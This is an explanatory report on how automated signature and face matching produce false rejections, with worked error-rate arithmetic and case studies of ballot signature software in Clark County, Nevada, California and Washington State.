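# Error Rates of Automated Identity Matching for Elderly, Disabled and Non-Native Writers

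## How automated matching decides, and how its errors are counted

Automated identity matching uses software to judge whether two samples, such as two signatures or two photographs of a face, come from the same person. Election offices use it to compare the signature on a postal ballot with one on file. Benefit offices, licensing offices and banks use it for remote identity verification, an online check that compares a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. Engineers class all these tools as biometric systems, which recognise people automatically by their bodies (a face, a fingerprint) or their behaviour (a voice, a way of signing).

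The tools make two kinds of mistake, rejecting people who are who they say they are and accepting people who are not. A person wrongly rejected may lose a vote, a pension payment or access to an account until an official corrects the mistake. There is reason to think that this happens more often to elderly people, disabled people and non-native writers, meaning those who sign or write in a language or script other than their first. It is hard to establish how much more often, partly because published error rates count different things. Some cover only the comparison software, some also include the camera, and a few cover the whole process through human review.

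### From sample to decision

*Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is the standard account of how these systems work and covers both faces and signatures. A camera, scanner or signing pad first captures a sample. A scanned envelope yields only the signature's finished ink trace, and comparing such traces is called offline verification. A signing pad or tablet also records the pen's position over time and often its pressure, which allows online verification.

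Software then cleans up the sample, finds the relevant part (the signature on the envelope, the face in the selfie) and extracts features, which are measurements that should stay much the same across one person's samples but differ between people. Many systems also check the sample's quality at this stage and ask for another if it is poor. Face systems often add a liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera.

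A comparison program sets these features against those of the reference sample, the signature or photograph already on file, and returns a similarity score. The score is on the algorithm's own scale and is neither a percentage nor a probability. *State of the Art in Biometrics* (Grother, Ngan and Watson), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2022 algorithm from the company Paravision gave the pair 0.383, a strong match on its scale. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave the pair 0.562, which was a failed match on its scale. Another company's scores run into the thousands.

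A score can be interpreted only against a threshold, the value above which the tool declares a match. Grother and colleagues describe the threshold as the system owner's way of carrying out a policy. An election office or bank that buys a tool can therefore usually set its own threshold, so two offices with the same software may reject genuine signatures at quite different rates.

The rules around the tool determine what happens when a score falls below the threshold. Automated signature verification (ASV), the kind of software that election offices use, accepts a pair of signatures or sends it to a person. A face check may instead allow three tries and then refuse. Retries help less than they would if failures were random. A tool that failed genuine users one time in ten purely at random would fail the same user three times in a row once in a thousand. But a hand that trembles on the first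 try will probably tremble on the second, and ISO warns that estimates that ignore such links between attempts can be far off. It tells testers to measure the whole transaction, including retries.

### Two errors and one threshold

A false rejection occurs when the tool, or a person reviewing its output, decides that two samples from the same person do not match. A false acceptance occurs when either one decides that samples from two different people match. The names vary by publication. NIST calls the rates of these errors the false non-match rate and the false match rate, and sometimes calls the errors false negatives and false positives.

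For disabled people a further distinction matters. The false non-match rate, as ISO defines it, counts only comparisons that the software completed. Somebody whose face the camera never properly captured does not enter it, and turns up instead in a separate failure-to-acquire rate. What ISO calls the false reject rate takes in both. For a single attempt the formula is:

false reject rate = failure-to-acquire rate + false non-match rate × (1 − failure-to-acquire rate)

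Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a camera gets no usable picture of 8% of blind users and that the software wrongly rejects 2% of the others. The false reject rate is then 0.08 + 0.02 × 0.92, or 9.8%. A vendor could still accurately report a false non-match rate of 2%, because that rate excludes the users without a usable picture. Neither figure includes people who could never register a reference sample, unless the tester adds them back.

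Raising a tool's threshold lets fewer strangers through but rejects more rightful users. To measure this trade-off, testers score pairs of samples by the same person and pairs by different people. At each possible threshold, they count the same-person pairs that score below it and the different-person pairs that do not.

*S-Pen Technology and Online Signatures* (Reyes-García, Garcia-Barrientos and colleagues, 2026) shows how sharply false rejections can rise when a system is set to accept fewer impostors. Fifteen volunteers each signed ten times on a Samsung phone and ten times on a tablet, and half of the signatures served as references for the other half. With the threshold strict enough to let through only 1% of the comparisons between different people, the method falsely rejected 31.4% of genuine signatures made on the same device as the reference. Allowing 5% through reduced false rejections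 to 18.9%. These high rates come from a small pilot with a simple method that involved no training, and the "impostors" had signed their own names rather than attempting forgeries. The results are a fair guide to how the two kinds of error trade off, but a poor guide to how commercial products perform.

Operators commonly choose a tolerable false acceptance rate first, then set the threshold that produces it on a large set of comparisons between different people. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2020), in *Fairness in Biometrics*, explain how this procedure can treat groups very unequally. They simulated scores for three groups and set a single threshold for all of them from their combined scores. The table gives the resulting false rejection rates.

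| False acceptance rate that the threshold aims at | Group 0 | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 7.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.6% | 9.2% | 30.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11.4% | 32.1% | 61.4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 36.9% | 63.7% | 85.5% |

As the threshold rises, the ratio of Group 2's error rate to Group 0's falls from about 71 to a little over 2, while the gap between the two rates grows from 7 to nearly 49 percentage points. Reporting only the ratio or only the gap can therefore make the same tool look fairer or less fair, depending on the threshold chosen.

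*Demographic Bias in Biometrics*, a survey by Drozdowski, Rathgeb and colleagues (2020), repeats a distinction between differential performance and differential outcomes. Differential performance is a difference in scores between groups, while differential outcomes are differences in their error rates at a particular threshold. One group can score lower without harm as long as the threshold is well below both groups' scores.

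One remedy is to lower the threshold for the group with lower scores. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel doubt that this would be ethical, because it deliberately treats people differently, and they note that the system would first have to sort people into groups and would sometimes sort them wrongly. Sorting is less of a problem for age than for race, because most agencies already hold a date of birth. But a lower threshold for elderly people would also make them easier to impersonate, and NIST's tests of face recognition already find more false acceptances among them.

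### Why some people fail more often

A tool recognises a person less reliably when that person's samples vary more. *Intrapersonal Parameter Optimization for Offline Handwritten Signature Augmentation* (2020) lists handwriting skill, age and health among the sources of variation within one writer's signatures, and adds that there are usually too few genuine samples per writer to train a model. Age and health should be considered separately. *Handwritten signatures in neurological and psychiatric disorders* (Vitale, Guidali and colleagues, 2026) reviewed sixteen studies and concluded that the signature, which people practise all their lives, holds up fairly well in general cognitive decline. Particular illnesses affect it more. Parkinson's disease shrinks the signature, and stroke slows the hand. On this evidence, a healthy 85-year-old may sign about as consistently as ever, while a 60-year-old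 with Parkinson's may not. The review excluded studies of signature verification, so it gives no rejection rates.

Non-native writers' signatures may vary more for a different reason. Somebody who grew up signing in Arabic or Chinese and now signs in Latin letters has practised the new signature far less, and constant repetition makes a signature automatic. ISO lists the alphabet of the writer's language among the factors that influence signature systems, but the rest of this explanation is a reasonable inference.

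Errors also rise as the reference sample gets older, an effect testers call template ageing. Galbally, Martinez-Diaz and Fierrez (2013), in *Aging in Biometrics*, ran three signature-matching systems on signatures from six sessions over 15 months and found that matching got worse even in that short time. They also tested ways of updating the reference to reduce the effect. Signatures and photographs on official files are often many years old. This affects elderly people and anyone who has recently become disabled, since a medical condition can change a person faster than normal ageing does. A person with a stable, lifelong impairment is less affected, because the reference already reflects it. An immigrant who gave a signature soon after arrival may also match poorly if the signature has settled since.

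Some evidence suggests that the passage of time should not be given too much weight. In one study that Vitale and colleagues reviewed, five raters compared new signatures from 74 people with mild cognitive impairment or dementia to the signatures on their identity cards. How much the raters thought each pair differed was unrelated to the number of years between the two signatures. A program may detect changes that human raters miss.

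Disability matters most directly at capture. ISO notes that a fixed camera can sit at the wrong height for a wheelchair user, that crutches make it hard to stand steadily, and that a blind person cannot see whether their face is in the frame. Signing on glass causes other problems. When volunteers in a study by Reyes-García and colleagues gave a reference signature on one device and signed on the other, false rejections rose from 18.9% to 39.6% at the looser threshold and from 31.4% to 58.7% at the stricter one. A voter who registered on one kind of pad and now signs on another, or on paper, is in the same position. Changing devices affects everybody, but presumably it affects people with a tremor or little experience of screens more than most.

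Grother and colleagues attribute many false rejections of faces to poor photography rather than the matching algorithm. They also describe how a design choice shifts errors from one category to another. A camera with no quality check never records a failure to capture, but it passes bad pictures to the matcher, which then rejects more people.

The most common explanation in public debate is training data. Developers train modern matchers on many examples, and a matcher trained on few people of some kind may handle them badly. Drozdowski and colleagues report that face algorithms from Asia recognised Asian faces more easily, while European ones did better with white faces. They also found that researchers on bias had studied age less than sex or race. According to Grother and colleagues, however, groups unfamiliar to an algorithm suffer mainly from false acceptances, not false rejections,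 because the algorithm scores their faces as too similar. This can still lead to more false rejections, because they advise setting the threshold to limit false acceptances in the worst-affected group, and a stricter threshold rejects more rightful users in every group. It is less clear whether the same pattern holds for signatures. Signature tools must cope with tremor and unfamiliar scripts, and a program trained on examples from healthy adults writing in one alphabet has little chance to learn either.

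### The tool's error and the error of the whole chain

A low score does not always lead to the loss of a ballot or a benefit. In many American election offices, a reviewer looks at the signatures that the software did not accept. If the reviewer also sees a mismatch, the office issues a challenge and holds the ballot back. The voter may then be able to cure the challenge through a second review or by confirming the signature. The rate at which genuine voters lose their ballots is the share that the software flags, multiplied by the share of those that reviewers reject and the share of those that are never cured.

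The following figures are invented. They cover genuine signatures only, so every rejection in them is an error.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine signatures | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| The tool flags | 4,500 (5%) | 1,500 (15%) |
| Reviewers reject | 450 (10% of those) | 150 (10% of those) |
| Voters cure | 270 (60% of those) | 75 (50% of those) |
| Ballots lost | 180 | 75 |
| Share of the group's ballots lost | 0.20% | 0.75% |

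The tool's error rate is three times as high for Group B as for Group A. By the end of the process, Group B loses ballots at 3.75 times Group A's rate. The reviewers treated both groups alike, so the whole increase comes from the cure stage. Half of Group B's challenged ballots stay uncured, against 40% of Group A's, a ratio of 1.25, and 3 × 1.25 = 3.75. Group B casts 10% of the ballots but accounts for 29% of those lost.

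If the tool flagged 5% of both groups, Group B would still lose 0.25% of its ballots against Group A's 0.20%, so equal flag rates would not close the gap. If the flag rates stayed as they were but reviewers rejected 20% of Group B's flagged signatures instead of 10%, Group B would lose ballots at 7.5 times Group A's rate. If Group B cured its ballots more often than Group A, the later steps would narrow the gap the tool had opened. The tool's flag rate alone is not enough to tell which of these is happening. A critic who says the software flags 15% of a group's genuine signatures and an official who says only 0.26% of all voters lost their ballots could both be describing this election correctly.

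Reviewers are also unlikely to be as neutral as the example assumes. They usually know that the software has flagged the pair, and Drozdowski and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to overestimate the accuracy of automated systems. Grother and colleagues call human ability to compare photographs of strangers' faces "variable and poor", with wide differences even among trained examiners. Human review therefore catches some of the tool's errors and may repeat others.

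### What a test covers, and what "accuracy" leaves out

Testers have three main ways of measuring a tool. One is a technology evaluation, which runs the matching algorithm alone on stored samples. It is cheap, it can cover millions of comparisons, and anyone with the same samples can repeat it exactly, which makes it the fairest way to rank products. It does not measure how often the camera fails to take a picture, or the effect of anything a human reviewer does afterwards.

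A scenario evaluation tests the whole system, including capture, with volunteers using it in a setting that imitates the real one. It can show what happens when a blind person tries to take a selfie. ISO's *Scenario evaluation methodology for user interaction influence in biometric system performance* (2021) gives rules for using such tests to measure how the device, users' attributes and the way they handle the system affect performance. Cost usually limits these tests to hundreds of volunteers, and few of them may be disabled unless the organisers deliberately recruit disabled people.

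Error rates are less certain for subgroups than for the whole sample because subgroups are smaller. By ISO's rule of thumb, if a test of *n* independent cases produces no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. If none of 300 volunteers is falsely rejected, the true false rejection rate could therefore be as high as about 1%. If only 20 of them are over 75, the rate for that age group could be as high as about 15%.

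An operational evaluation measures a live system with its real users. It comes closest to what a pensioner or voter would want to know. But nobody can say for certain which of the people turned away were impostors, so false rejections are hard to count.

Grother and colleagues list questions left open by the sales claim "our algorithm is 99.5% accurate", including what false acceptance rate goes with the figure, how the system resolves failures, and whether performance is even across age, race and sex. An average can hide large differences between groups. If a tool falsely rejects 15% of a group that makes up 2% of its users, and 0.2% of everyone else, its average false rejection rate is 0.3% + 0.196%, just under 0.5%, and the vendor can truthfully advertise 99.5% accuracy.

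To conform to the ISO standard, testers must report false rejection and false acceptance rates together, at the same thresholds. They must also report the time between the reference and test samples, the age and sex make-up of the test group, and how they recruited it. The standard discourages single-figure summaries. It does not require error rates for each group, saying only that showing them "can be useful". A vendor can therefore comply fully and list the ages of its volunteers without publishing how often the tool rejected the oldest of them.

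## Signature-matching software in American ballot counting

Banks run automated signature verification (ASV) on cheques largely out of public view. American election offices use similar software on postal ballot envelopes, where candidates, reporters and judges can ask questions about it. Most public data on its performance therefore come from counties, courts and journalists. Vendors have published claims of accuracy but few numbers.

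### An envelope's path through the count

The best-documented example is Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. The county bought a machine called Agilis from Runbeck Election Services to handle the surge in postal voting in 2020. Opponents sued over the machine that year, and the Nevada Supreme Court's *Law v. Whitmer* (2020) includes the trial judge's findings on how it worked. Agilis photographs each envelope, checks that it bears a signature, weighs it to see whether it holds a single ballot, and reads a barcode to confirm that the ballot belongs to the current election. Runbeck sells it with signature software from Parascript, a Colorado company.

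The software compares the signature on the photographed envelope with one from the voter's registration file and scores the match from 1 to 100. If the score reaches the county's threshold, the envelope goes on to counting without anyone examining the signature. Otherwise, an election worker compares the two signatures on a screen.

Parascript's 2020 white paper, *How Automated Signature Verification Supports Efficient, Reliable Vote-by-Mail Programs*, describes four methods that feed into the score. One breaks each signature into a sequence drawn from 64 basic pen motions and tries to align the two sequences. Another joins distinctive points into triangles and compares the triangles' shapes. A third compares fragments of the signatures, and a neural network (a program that learns from examples) compares more than 30 overall features, such as slant and proportions. Parascript trained the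 software on "hundreds of thousands" of genuine and forged signatures but does not describe the people who wrote them. The paper says the 64 motions are enough to form every handwritten letter but names no script, which leaves unclear whether the method suits signatures in Chinese or Arabic.

San Bernardino County, in southern California, tells voters that its software "does not determine whether a signature is valid or invalid". The software assigns a confidence rating, and staff compare the signatures by hand if the rating falls below a threshold set by the county's Registrar of Voters. Ballots with ratings above the threshold apparently get no manual comparison, so for those ballots the software does in effect decide that the signature is valid. Colorado law explicitly gives software this role. Under the statute, as reprinted by the legal reference site LegalFix, a signature matched by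 the device is "deemed verified", and an election judge compares only the signatures that the device could not match.

The software in these places can accept a signature but cannot make the final decision to reject one. A human reviewer decides whether to accept the signatures it flags, and that review carries its own risks. In survey experiments by Herndon (2026), lay people accepted White signatures more readily than non-White ones of equal authenticity and penmanship.

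Counties review signatures in several steps. In Clark County, a worker who was unsure about a signature passed it on for comparison with the voter's whole signature history, and the registrar made a final check if doubt remained. Nevada law allowed a rejection only if at least two employees agreed that the signature differed in "multiple, significant and obvious respects" from those on file. In Douglas County, Colorado, election judges from different parties compare the signature with older ballot envelopes, registration forms and the voter's driving licence. If they still cannot verify it, the county writes to the voter, who has until eight days after election day to fix the problem.

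In October 2023, Arapahoe County, Colorado, rejected the postal ballot of Peter Cronas, who was almost 79, because the signature did not match the one on his driving licence. "My hands shake when I write," he told the elections office. The county resolved the problem, and he kept up his 57-year voting record. Arapahoe's equipment compares signatures before people do, so the software and the reviewers probably both failed to recognise a signature altered by tremor. The county presents the case as a success for its safeguards, which it was, but Cronas had to notice the rejection and respond to it.

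### Which counties use the software

Outsiders have to piece together the list of users from news reports, court papers and counties' websites. In October 2020 the news site VentureBeat cited a Reuters count of at least 29 counties in eight states, most of which used Parascript's software. Those counties included Denver, Douglas, Larimer and Adams in Colorado. Parascript's white paper also lists Oregon, Washington and Utah as states that use the technology. Also in October 2020, a Nevada judge found that Cook County in Illinois (which includes Chicago), Salt Lake City and Houston used the Agilis, but the machine also sorts and weighs envelopes, so its users do not necessarily run the signature software.

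The Reuters count is now six years old. Among large counties, San Bernardino describes the software on its website as part of its current procedure, and after the 2023 election Arapahoe described its own use. California and Colorado law expressly allow counties to use it. None of this gives a reliable national total for 2026.

Parascript's software approves very different shares of signatures in different places. According to the Reuters figures, it approved 20% in Denver, 40% in Douglas County and 50% in Larimer County. Clark County's share was about 30%. Some of the variation comes from image quality rather than from voters. Adams County's approval rate jumped after it printed a box around the signature space, which made the images more readable, and Larimer's fell when more of its reference samples came from blurry motor vehicle records.

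Parascript's white paper says that the software verifies "a large percentage of ballots" in Denver, leaving a smaller part for people. But if Reuters was right, people there were reviewing four signatures in five. Denver may have changed its threshold or its images between the two accounts, but a county that bought the software because of the white paper could have had to review many more signatures by hand than it expected.

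### What the vendors publish as validation

Parascript's main public evidence for elections is a recent study in "a Colorado county", which the company writes on its product page, *SignatureXpert.AI*, confirmed the accuracy of two versions of its software. The county scanned the envelopes and the software scored the signatures. Signatures that met "a predefined operating point", meaning a threshold fixed in advance, were accepted, and the rest were sent to a person. The company then compared the results of the two versions.

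Its description leaves out nearly everything that a buyer would need to judge the result:

| Question | What Parascript's description gives |
|---|---|
| Which county, and which election? | "A Colorado county", no election named |
| How many signatures? | No figure |
| What was the threshold? | "Predefined", no value |
| What share did the software accept? | No figure |
| How many false rejections and false acceptances? | No figure for either |
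| Who decided which signatures were genuine? | No account, beyond human review of signatures below the threshold |
| Did anyone record voters' age, disability or language? | No mention |

The most important question is who decided which signatures were genuine. If people reviewed only the signatures that the software did not accept, the study could show how often the software flagged a signature that reviewers then approved, which is a rough measure of false rejection. It could not show how often the software accepted a forgery, because nobody would have examined the accepted signatures. Even the measure of false rejection would depend on the reviewers, who sometimes reject genuine signatures too. A comparison between two versions of one company's product also does not show how either performs against trained staff or a competitor's product.

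The white paper makes stronger claims, saying that ASV outperforms trained election personnel and gives more consistent results, again without error rates. The claim of consistency is plausible in one sense, since a program gives the same pair of images the same score every time, while tired reviewers' judgments drift. But a program can be consistently wrong about the same people. The paper lists health and age among the things that alter signatures, and warns that human reviewers may reject young voters with little practice in signing and voters whose registration records are old. Parascript's answer is that the software looks for characteristics that stay stable as a signature changes. A table of false rejections by age would test that claim, but the paper doesn't include one.

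Better software does not remove the difficulty of a bad reference sample. In May 2020, Parascript announced a version that could compare ballot signatures with those on driving licences, and advertised its ability to clean up images (Parascript 2020). That November, the software in Clark County could not read many of the county's licence signatures. The court findings do not identify the version the county used.

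VentureBeat reported in 2020 that companies such as Parascript did not have to disclose their error rates. Runbeck's president testified in the Nevada case that the company recommends no particular threshold and advises customers to run their own tests. Clark County did test its machine before each election, but the findings give only the setting it chose, not the number of signatures tested or the errors found. The evidence may exist in county files, but not in a form that other counties can learn from. Liz O'Sullivan of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, told VentureBeat that outsiders could not test the algorithms because they "aren't available for public use."

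### California counties with and without software

Researchers can still compare places that use the software with places that do not. Arjon, Bloomgarden and colleagues (2020) did this for California in *Signature Verification and Mail Ballots*, part of a Stanford Law School project. For the statistics, the team used data on all the state's counties from 2004 to 2018 from the Election Administration and Voting Survey, a federal questionnaire that local election offices fill in. They also interviewed officials in 33 of the 58 counties, which together hold more than 80% of Californians. *Signature Verification and Mail Ballots* does not attribute quotations to individual officials, a condition that probably made them more candid.

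The interviews showed wide differences in envelope design, training, the use of software and the help given to voters whose ballots were rejected. According to Stanford Law School's *Your Vote, Your Signature*, a voter's chance of having a ballot rejected, and of correcting the rejection, depended on where the voter lived.

The best-known statistical finding about the software, as summarised by VentureBeat, is an increase of 1.7 percentage points, or 74%, in the rejection rate in counties that used signature-matching systems without human review. This implies a rise from about 2.3% to about 4.0%. Both rates are higher than in the March 2020 primary, when the number of rejected postal ballots in California set a record and rejections for every reason, including lateness, came to about 1.5% of votes. The mismatch might come from averaging across counties and years in a way that gives a small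 county as much weight as Los Angeles, but VentureBeat did not explain the basis for the 2.3%. The finding therefore does not establish that software causes 1.7% of Californians to lose their votes.

The finding also applies only to software used without human review, and California law no longer permits rejections based on software alone. The state did not assign the software to counties at random, and counties that buy it may differ from others in size, staffing and envelope design, each of which could affect rejections. The federal survey collects only county totals, so it cannot show whether any additional rejections fell on older voters, disabled voters or non-native writers. The study does support the conclusions that human review of low scores matters a good deal and that two voters with the same handwriting could fare differently in different counties.

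### The dispute over Clark County's machine

The dispute in Clark County was over the signature-matching threshold on its Agilis machine, which comes preset at 50. The county lowered it to 40 after testing the machine before the June 2020 primary, and kept that setting for the November election after further tests. Donald Trump's campaign objected that the county had lowered the setting so that the machine would pass ballots with "just a 40% signature match", as the Washington Examiner's *Eight of nine mismatched signatures accepted in Nevada mail-in ballot experiment* put it.

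Judge James Todd Russell found that this misread the scale, because the setting of 40 is a cut-off score, not a percentage. Many jurisdictions use a setting below 50. Russell also found that any setting between 15 and 85 would produce much the same results, because the share of signatures accepted changes sharply only near the ends of the scale. The only evidence he cited for this was testimony from Runbeck's president. If that testimony is correct, most pairs score either very high or very low, and the threshold matters far less in practice than it did in the simulation by de Freitas Pereira and Marcel.

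The quality of the reference samples mattered more. Many were Department of Motor Vehicles images with a resolution below 200 dots per inch, which the software could not recognise as signatures, so it passed those envelopes to a person. The software accepted roughly 30% of signatures and flagged the rest. The table shows what happened to the ballots after that. The court gave exact figures for the last three rows, and the others are approximate figures calculated from its percentages.

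| Stage | Ballots | Share of postal ballots |
|---|---|---|
| The machine accepts | about 136,000 | 30% |
| Staff compare by hand | about 318,000 | 70% |
| Staff reject at first | 6,864 | 1.51% |
| Voters cure | 5,506 | 1.21% |
| Ballots lost | 1,358 | 0.30% |

These numbers allow a rough estimate of the software's false rejection rate, which no vendor has published. Nearly all the ballots were genuine. The judge accepted an analysis by the statistician Michael Herron, who estimated that at most 0.00054% of votes in Nevada between 2012 and 2020 were illegal. Staff accepted about 68 or 69 of every 70 signatures that the software flagged. Measured against their decisions, the software's false rejection rate was close to 70%, and unreadable reference images accounted for much of it. Four out of five voters whose signatures the staff rejected later confirmed them, so at least 80% of the staff's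 rejections were false, unless impostors were also going through the cure process.

Neither estimate can be broken down by age, disability or language, because the court had no such figures. Nobody in the case had asked for them. The plaintiffs wanted the county to accept fewer signatures, and the argument was about forgeries the machine might have accepted.

On 29 October 2020 Judge James Wilson rejected a challenge to the Agilis from the Trump campaign and the state Republican Party. Russell's December ruling, *Law v. Whitmer* (2020, FindLaw), quotes Wilson's finding that nobody had presented evidence that the machine's setting had led to a fraudulent ballot being accepted "or any valid ballot invalidated". On 3 November the state's Supreme Court refused to stop the machine while the plaintiffs appealed. The plaintiffs then agreed to drop the appeal in return for better public viewing of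 the tables where staff copied damaged or unreadable ballots, and the settlement let the county keep using the Agilis. In *Declaration of Gregory L. Zunino* (2020), the state's deputy solicitor general told a federal court that testimony had shown the machine to be "highly reliable" and to approve only the most precise matches. That may well be true of its acceptances, but the machine also flagged a great many genuine signatures.

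Two Republican congressional campaigns brought the federal case with Jill Stokke, a Las Vegas voter who said somebody else had cast her ballot, and another plaintiff. Snyder's *Federal judge blocks another attempt to stop use of signature verification machine* reported that Judge Andrew Gordon turned them down after a hearing of nearly two hours. Russell dismissed the last challenge on 4 December, and the Nevada Supreme Court affirmed his decision four days later. Russell thought the law required clear and convincing proof, but added that the claims would have failed under any standard.

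One of his comparisons is also relevant to false rejections. Washoe County, which includes Reno, did not use the Agilis that November, and its staff initially rejected 1.53% of postal ballots for mismatched signatures, almost the same as Clark's 1.51%. Clark's staff saw only 70% of the signatures, so they rejected about 2.2% of those they examined, as would be expected if the software had cleared the easy cases and left the doubtful ones to people. If so, it saved a great deal of labour and changed very few outcomes. But the two counties have different voters and reviewers, and similar overall rates could still hide differences between old and young voters.

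In *Clark County election officials accepted my signature — on 8 ballot envelopes*, the Las Vegas columnist Victor Joecks described his own test of the county's signature checks. He wrote nine voters' names in his cursive, and each voter copied his version onto their own envelope. He chose this method to stay within the law, though accounts of the test often suggest that he signed the envelopes himself. The county accepted eight of the nine. Joecks called this an 89% failure rate in catching mismatched signatures, but with only nine envelopes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to almost 100%.

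It is also unclear what failed, because Joecks did not report whether the software or the staff had accepted the envelopes. Since the software cleared only about three envelopes in ten, staff probably accepted most of them. His test was a reasonable way to check whether the county would notice an unfamiliar signature, and it suggests that the county often would not. But the rightful voter had signed every envelope, so under the strict definitions the eight acceptances were correct and the ninth decision was a false rejection. The leniency that worried Joecks would also help a voter whose signature had changed after a stroke. He repeated the test two years later and reported, in *Clark County accepted my signature on 6 mail ballot envelopes*, that six more envelopes had been accepted.

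### Rules for testing and auditing the software

The federal Election Assistance Commission, a clearing house for election administration, offers only guidance. According to VentureBeat, the commission advised offices in 2020 to set the software to accept only nearly perfect matches and to have people double-check a sample, but it did not define an acceptable error rate or a sample size. The strict setting guards against false acceptances, but it also sends more genuine signatures to human reviewers, and a disproportionate share of those will come from voters whose signatures vary most. Parascript's white paper proposes a slightly broader approach, a two-way audit in which people check a sample of the software's decisions and the software checks a sample of theirs.

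A Colorado statute lets election offices accept signatures that a device has matched, and the state's election rules add testing and sampling. Checking a sample of accepted signatures can catch forgeries that the software missed, but not genuine signatures that it failed to match, because the software flags those for human review. To count them, an office would have to record how many flagged signatures its reviewers approved and break the figure down by voters' ages, which it already has on file. This would take little extra work, because the reviewers already make these decisions.

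California regulates the signature comparison in more detail than it regulates the software. After the Stanford study, the secretary of state issued emergency regulations for the 2020 election, and a 2021 law, Senate Bill 503, made much of their content law. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 25* (2025) reprints the resulting rules alongside its proposed changes. Officials must presume that the signature is the voter's. They need to find only similar characteristics, not an exact match, and must consider innocent explanations such as haste or a style that has changed with time. They must accept a properly made X or signature stamp, which matters to people who cannot write. If the software finds no match, the signature can be rejected only if two additional officials each find, beyond reasonable doubt, that it differs in multiple, significant and obvious respects from all those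 on file. The voter then has a chance to fix the problem.

These rules protect voters after the software has flagged their signatures. Counties that use software must follow the secretary of state's regulations, but the statute does not set a threshold or require an accuracy test or error rates. A presumption that the signature is genuine is also hard to translate into a score. A registrar who set the threshold at 90 and one who set it at 20 could both say they were honouring the presumption, as long as people reviewed whatever the software flagged.

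A 2025 bill by the Republicans Carl DeMaio and Bill Essayli, Assembly Bill 25, would require the State Auditor to examine random samples of each county's signature comparisons and report within 90 days of every election. A county with an error rate of 5% or more would have to send the secretary of state a plan to correct it. The audit was a small part of the bill, which would also require proof of citizenship to register and identification to vote, and would stop some counties from mailing ballots to every voter.

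The 5% trigger would do little for wrongly rejected voters because the bill counts errors in all comparisons together, and counties accept the overwhelming majority of signatures. A California county that rejected 1.51% of ballots, as Clark County's staff initially did, could be wrong about every rejection and still be well below the trigger if it made no mistakes among its acceptances. Separate triggers for false rejections and false acceptances would avoid this, as would a sample drawn only from rejected ballots. The bill also does not set a sample size, and the auditor would judge whether officials had followed the rules for comparing signatures, not who signed.

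As amended in April 2025, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 3* (2025), by the Democrat Sabrina Cervantes, would forbid officials to consider a voter's name, gender or address, or the time spent reviewing a signature. To improve the reference samples, counties would pass on signature data when a voter moved and add the signature from a successful cure to their databases. The envelope would have to tell voters that officials will compare their signature with those on file, including the one on their driving licence. For voters whose handwriting has changed, adding the newer signature is probably the most useful of these measures, because it could prevent the same false rejection at the next election. Like AB 25, however, the bill would not require anyone to audit or test the software.

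The UCLA Voting Rights Project's *Improving Signature Verification and Curing Processes in California*, submitted to the state Senate's elections committee, asks the state to commission NIST to test the signature-matching software from vendors that California counties commonly use, for both accuracy and bias. It also recommends reviewing the technology and staff training after every election, requiring three people to agree unanimously before a rejection, and sending all voters signature-update forms before general elections. By the project's count, counties rejected 47,265 ballots over signatures in the 2022 general election, 8,508 of them in Orange County.

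A NIST test would be a technology evaluation. It would measure the false rejection rates of competing products on the same signatures and at the same false acceptance rate, which is the main information that vendors leave out. Its value to the groups most at risk would depend on which signatures it used. Clean signatures from volunteers would not include the low-resolution licence images that the software could not handle in Clark County. County files would include those images, along with dates of birth and, for many voters, signatures from several elections. The effect of disability would be harder to test because voter files seldom record it, and the testers would probably have to recruit people with tremor or paralysis themselves. The project's request for a test of "bias" does not specify which groups the test should cover, and its proposed county audits would break rejections down only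 by race and ethnicity.

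## Which voters' signatures are rejected in Washington State and California

Washington State votes almost entirely by post, and its records include each voter's date of birth, the reason for any challenge, and whether the voter cured it, none of which the court in the Clark County case had. *Patterns and Trends in Rejected Mailed Ballots in Washington State* (Allard, Wright and colleagues, 2025) uses these records to track 23.9 million ballots from the August primaries and November general elections of 2020 to 2024. Nearly all the state's counties compare signatures by eye, so the study mostly measures human reviewers' decisions. It shows who loses votes when people do the matching, which is the baseline needed to evaluate any claim about software.

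### From challenge to rejection

The signature on file in Washington usually comes from the Department of Licensing, which captures it when it issues a driving licence or state identity card. Under state guidelines, reviewers should compare style, proportions, spacing and unusual traits, and find a "cluster of differences" before deciding that two different people signed. If a reviewer finds a mismatch or a missing signature, the county challenges the ballot. A colleague may then review it again and accept it before the county contacts the voter. Otherwise the county posts the voter a form to sign and return. On the day the county certifies its results, a canvassing board rejects any challenged ballots that are still unresolved.

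Over the ten elections, counties challenged 376,138 ballots, or 1.6%. Three in four had a signature that seemed not to match, and the rest had no signature. About 58% of the challenged ballots eventually counted, mostly because the voter answered the notice. Counties rejected 0.4% of the ballots cast in primaries and 0.6% of those cast in general elections for mismatches that were never resolved. In a few of these cases someone else had signed, since people in one household sometimes sign each other's envelopes by mistake.

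### Age

In the table, the challenge and cure rates cover all ten elections and include missing signatures. The rejection rates cover general elections only.

| Age | Ballots challenged | Challenges cured | Rejected for mismatch | Rejected as late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 25 | 5.2% | 46.9% | 2.56% | 0.53% |
| 26 to 45 | 2.2% | 55.1% | 0.86% | 0.33% |
| 46 to 65 | 1.1% | 63.5% | 0.29% | 0.26% |
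| 66 or older | 0.7% | 73.4% | 0.09% | 0.16% |

Counties challenged the youngest voters more than seven times as often as the oldest, and the youngest cured a smaller share of their challenges. Out of every 10,000 ballots from voters aged 18 to 25, about 276 ended with an uncured challenge, against about 19 from voters aged 66 or older. These figures run against the common claim that signature checks reject older voters most. The second review inside the county office also helped older voters more, clearing about 18% of their challenged ballots without any notice to the voter, compared with 11% for the youngest group.

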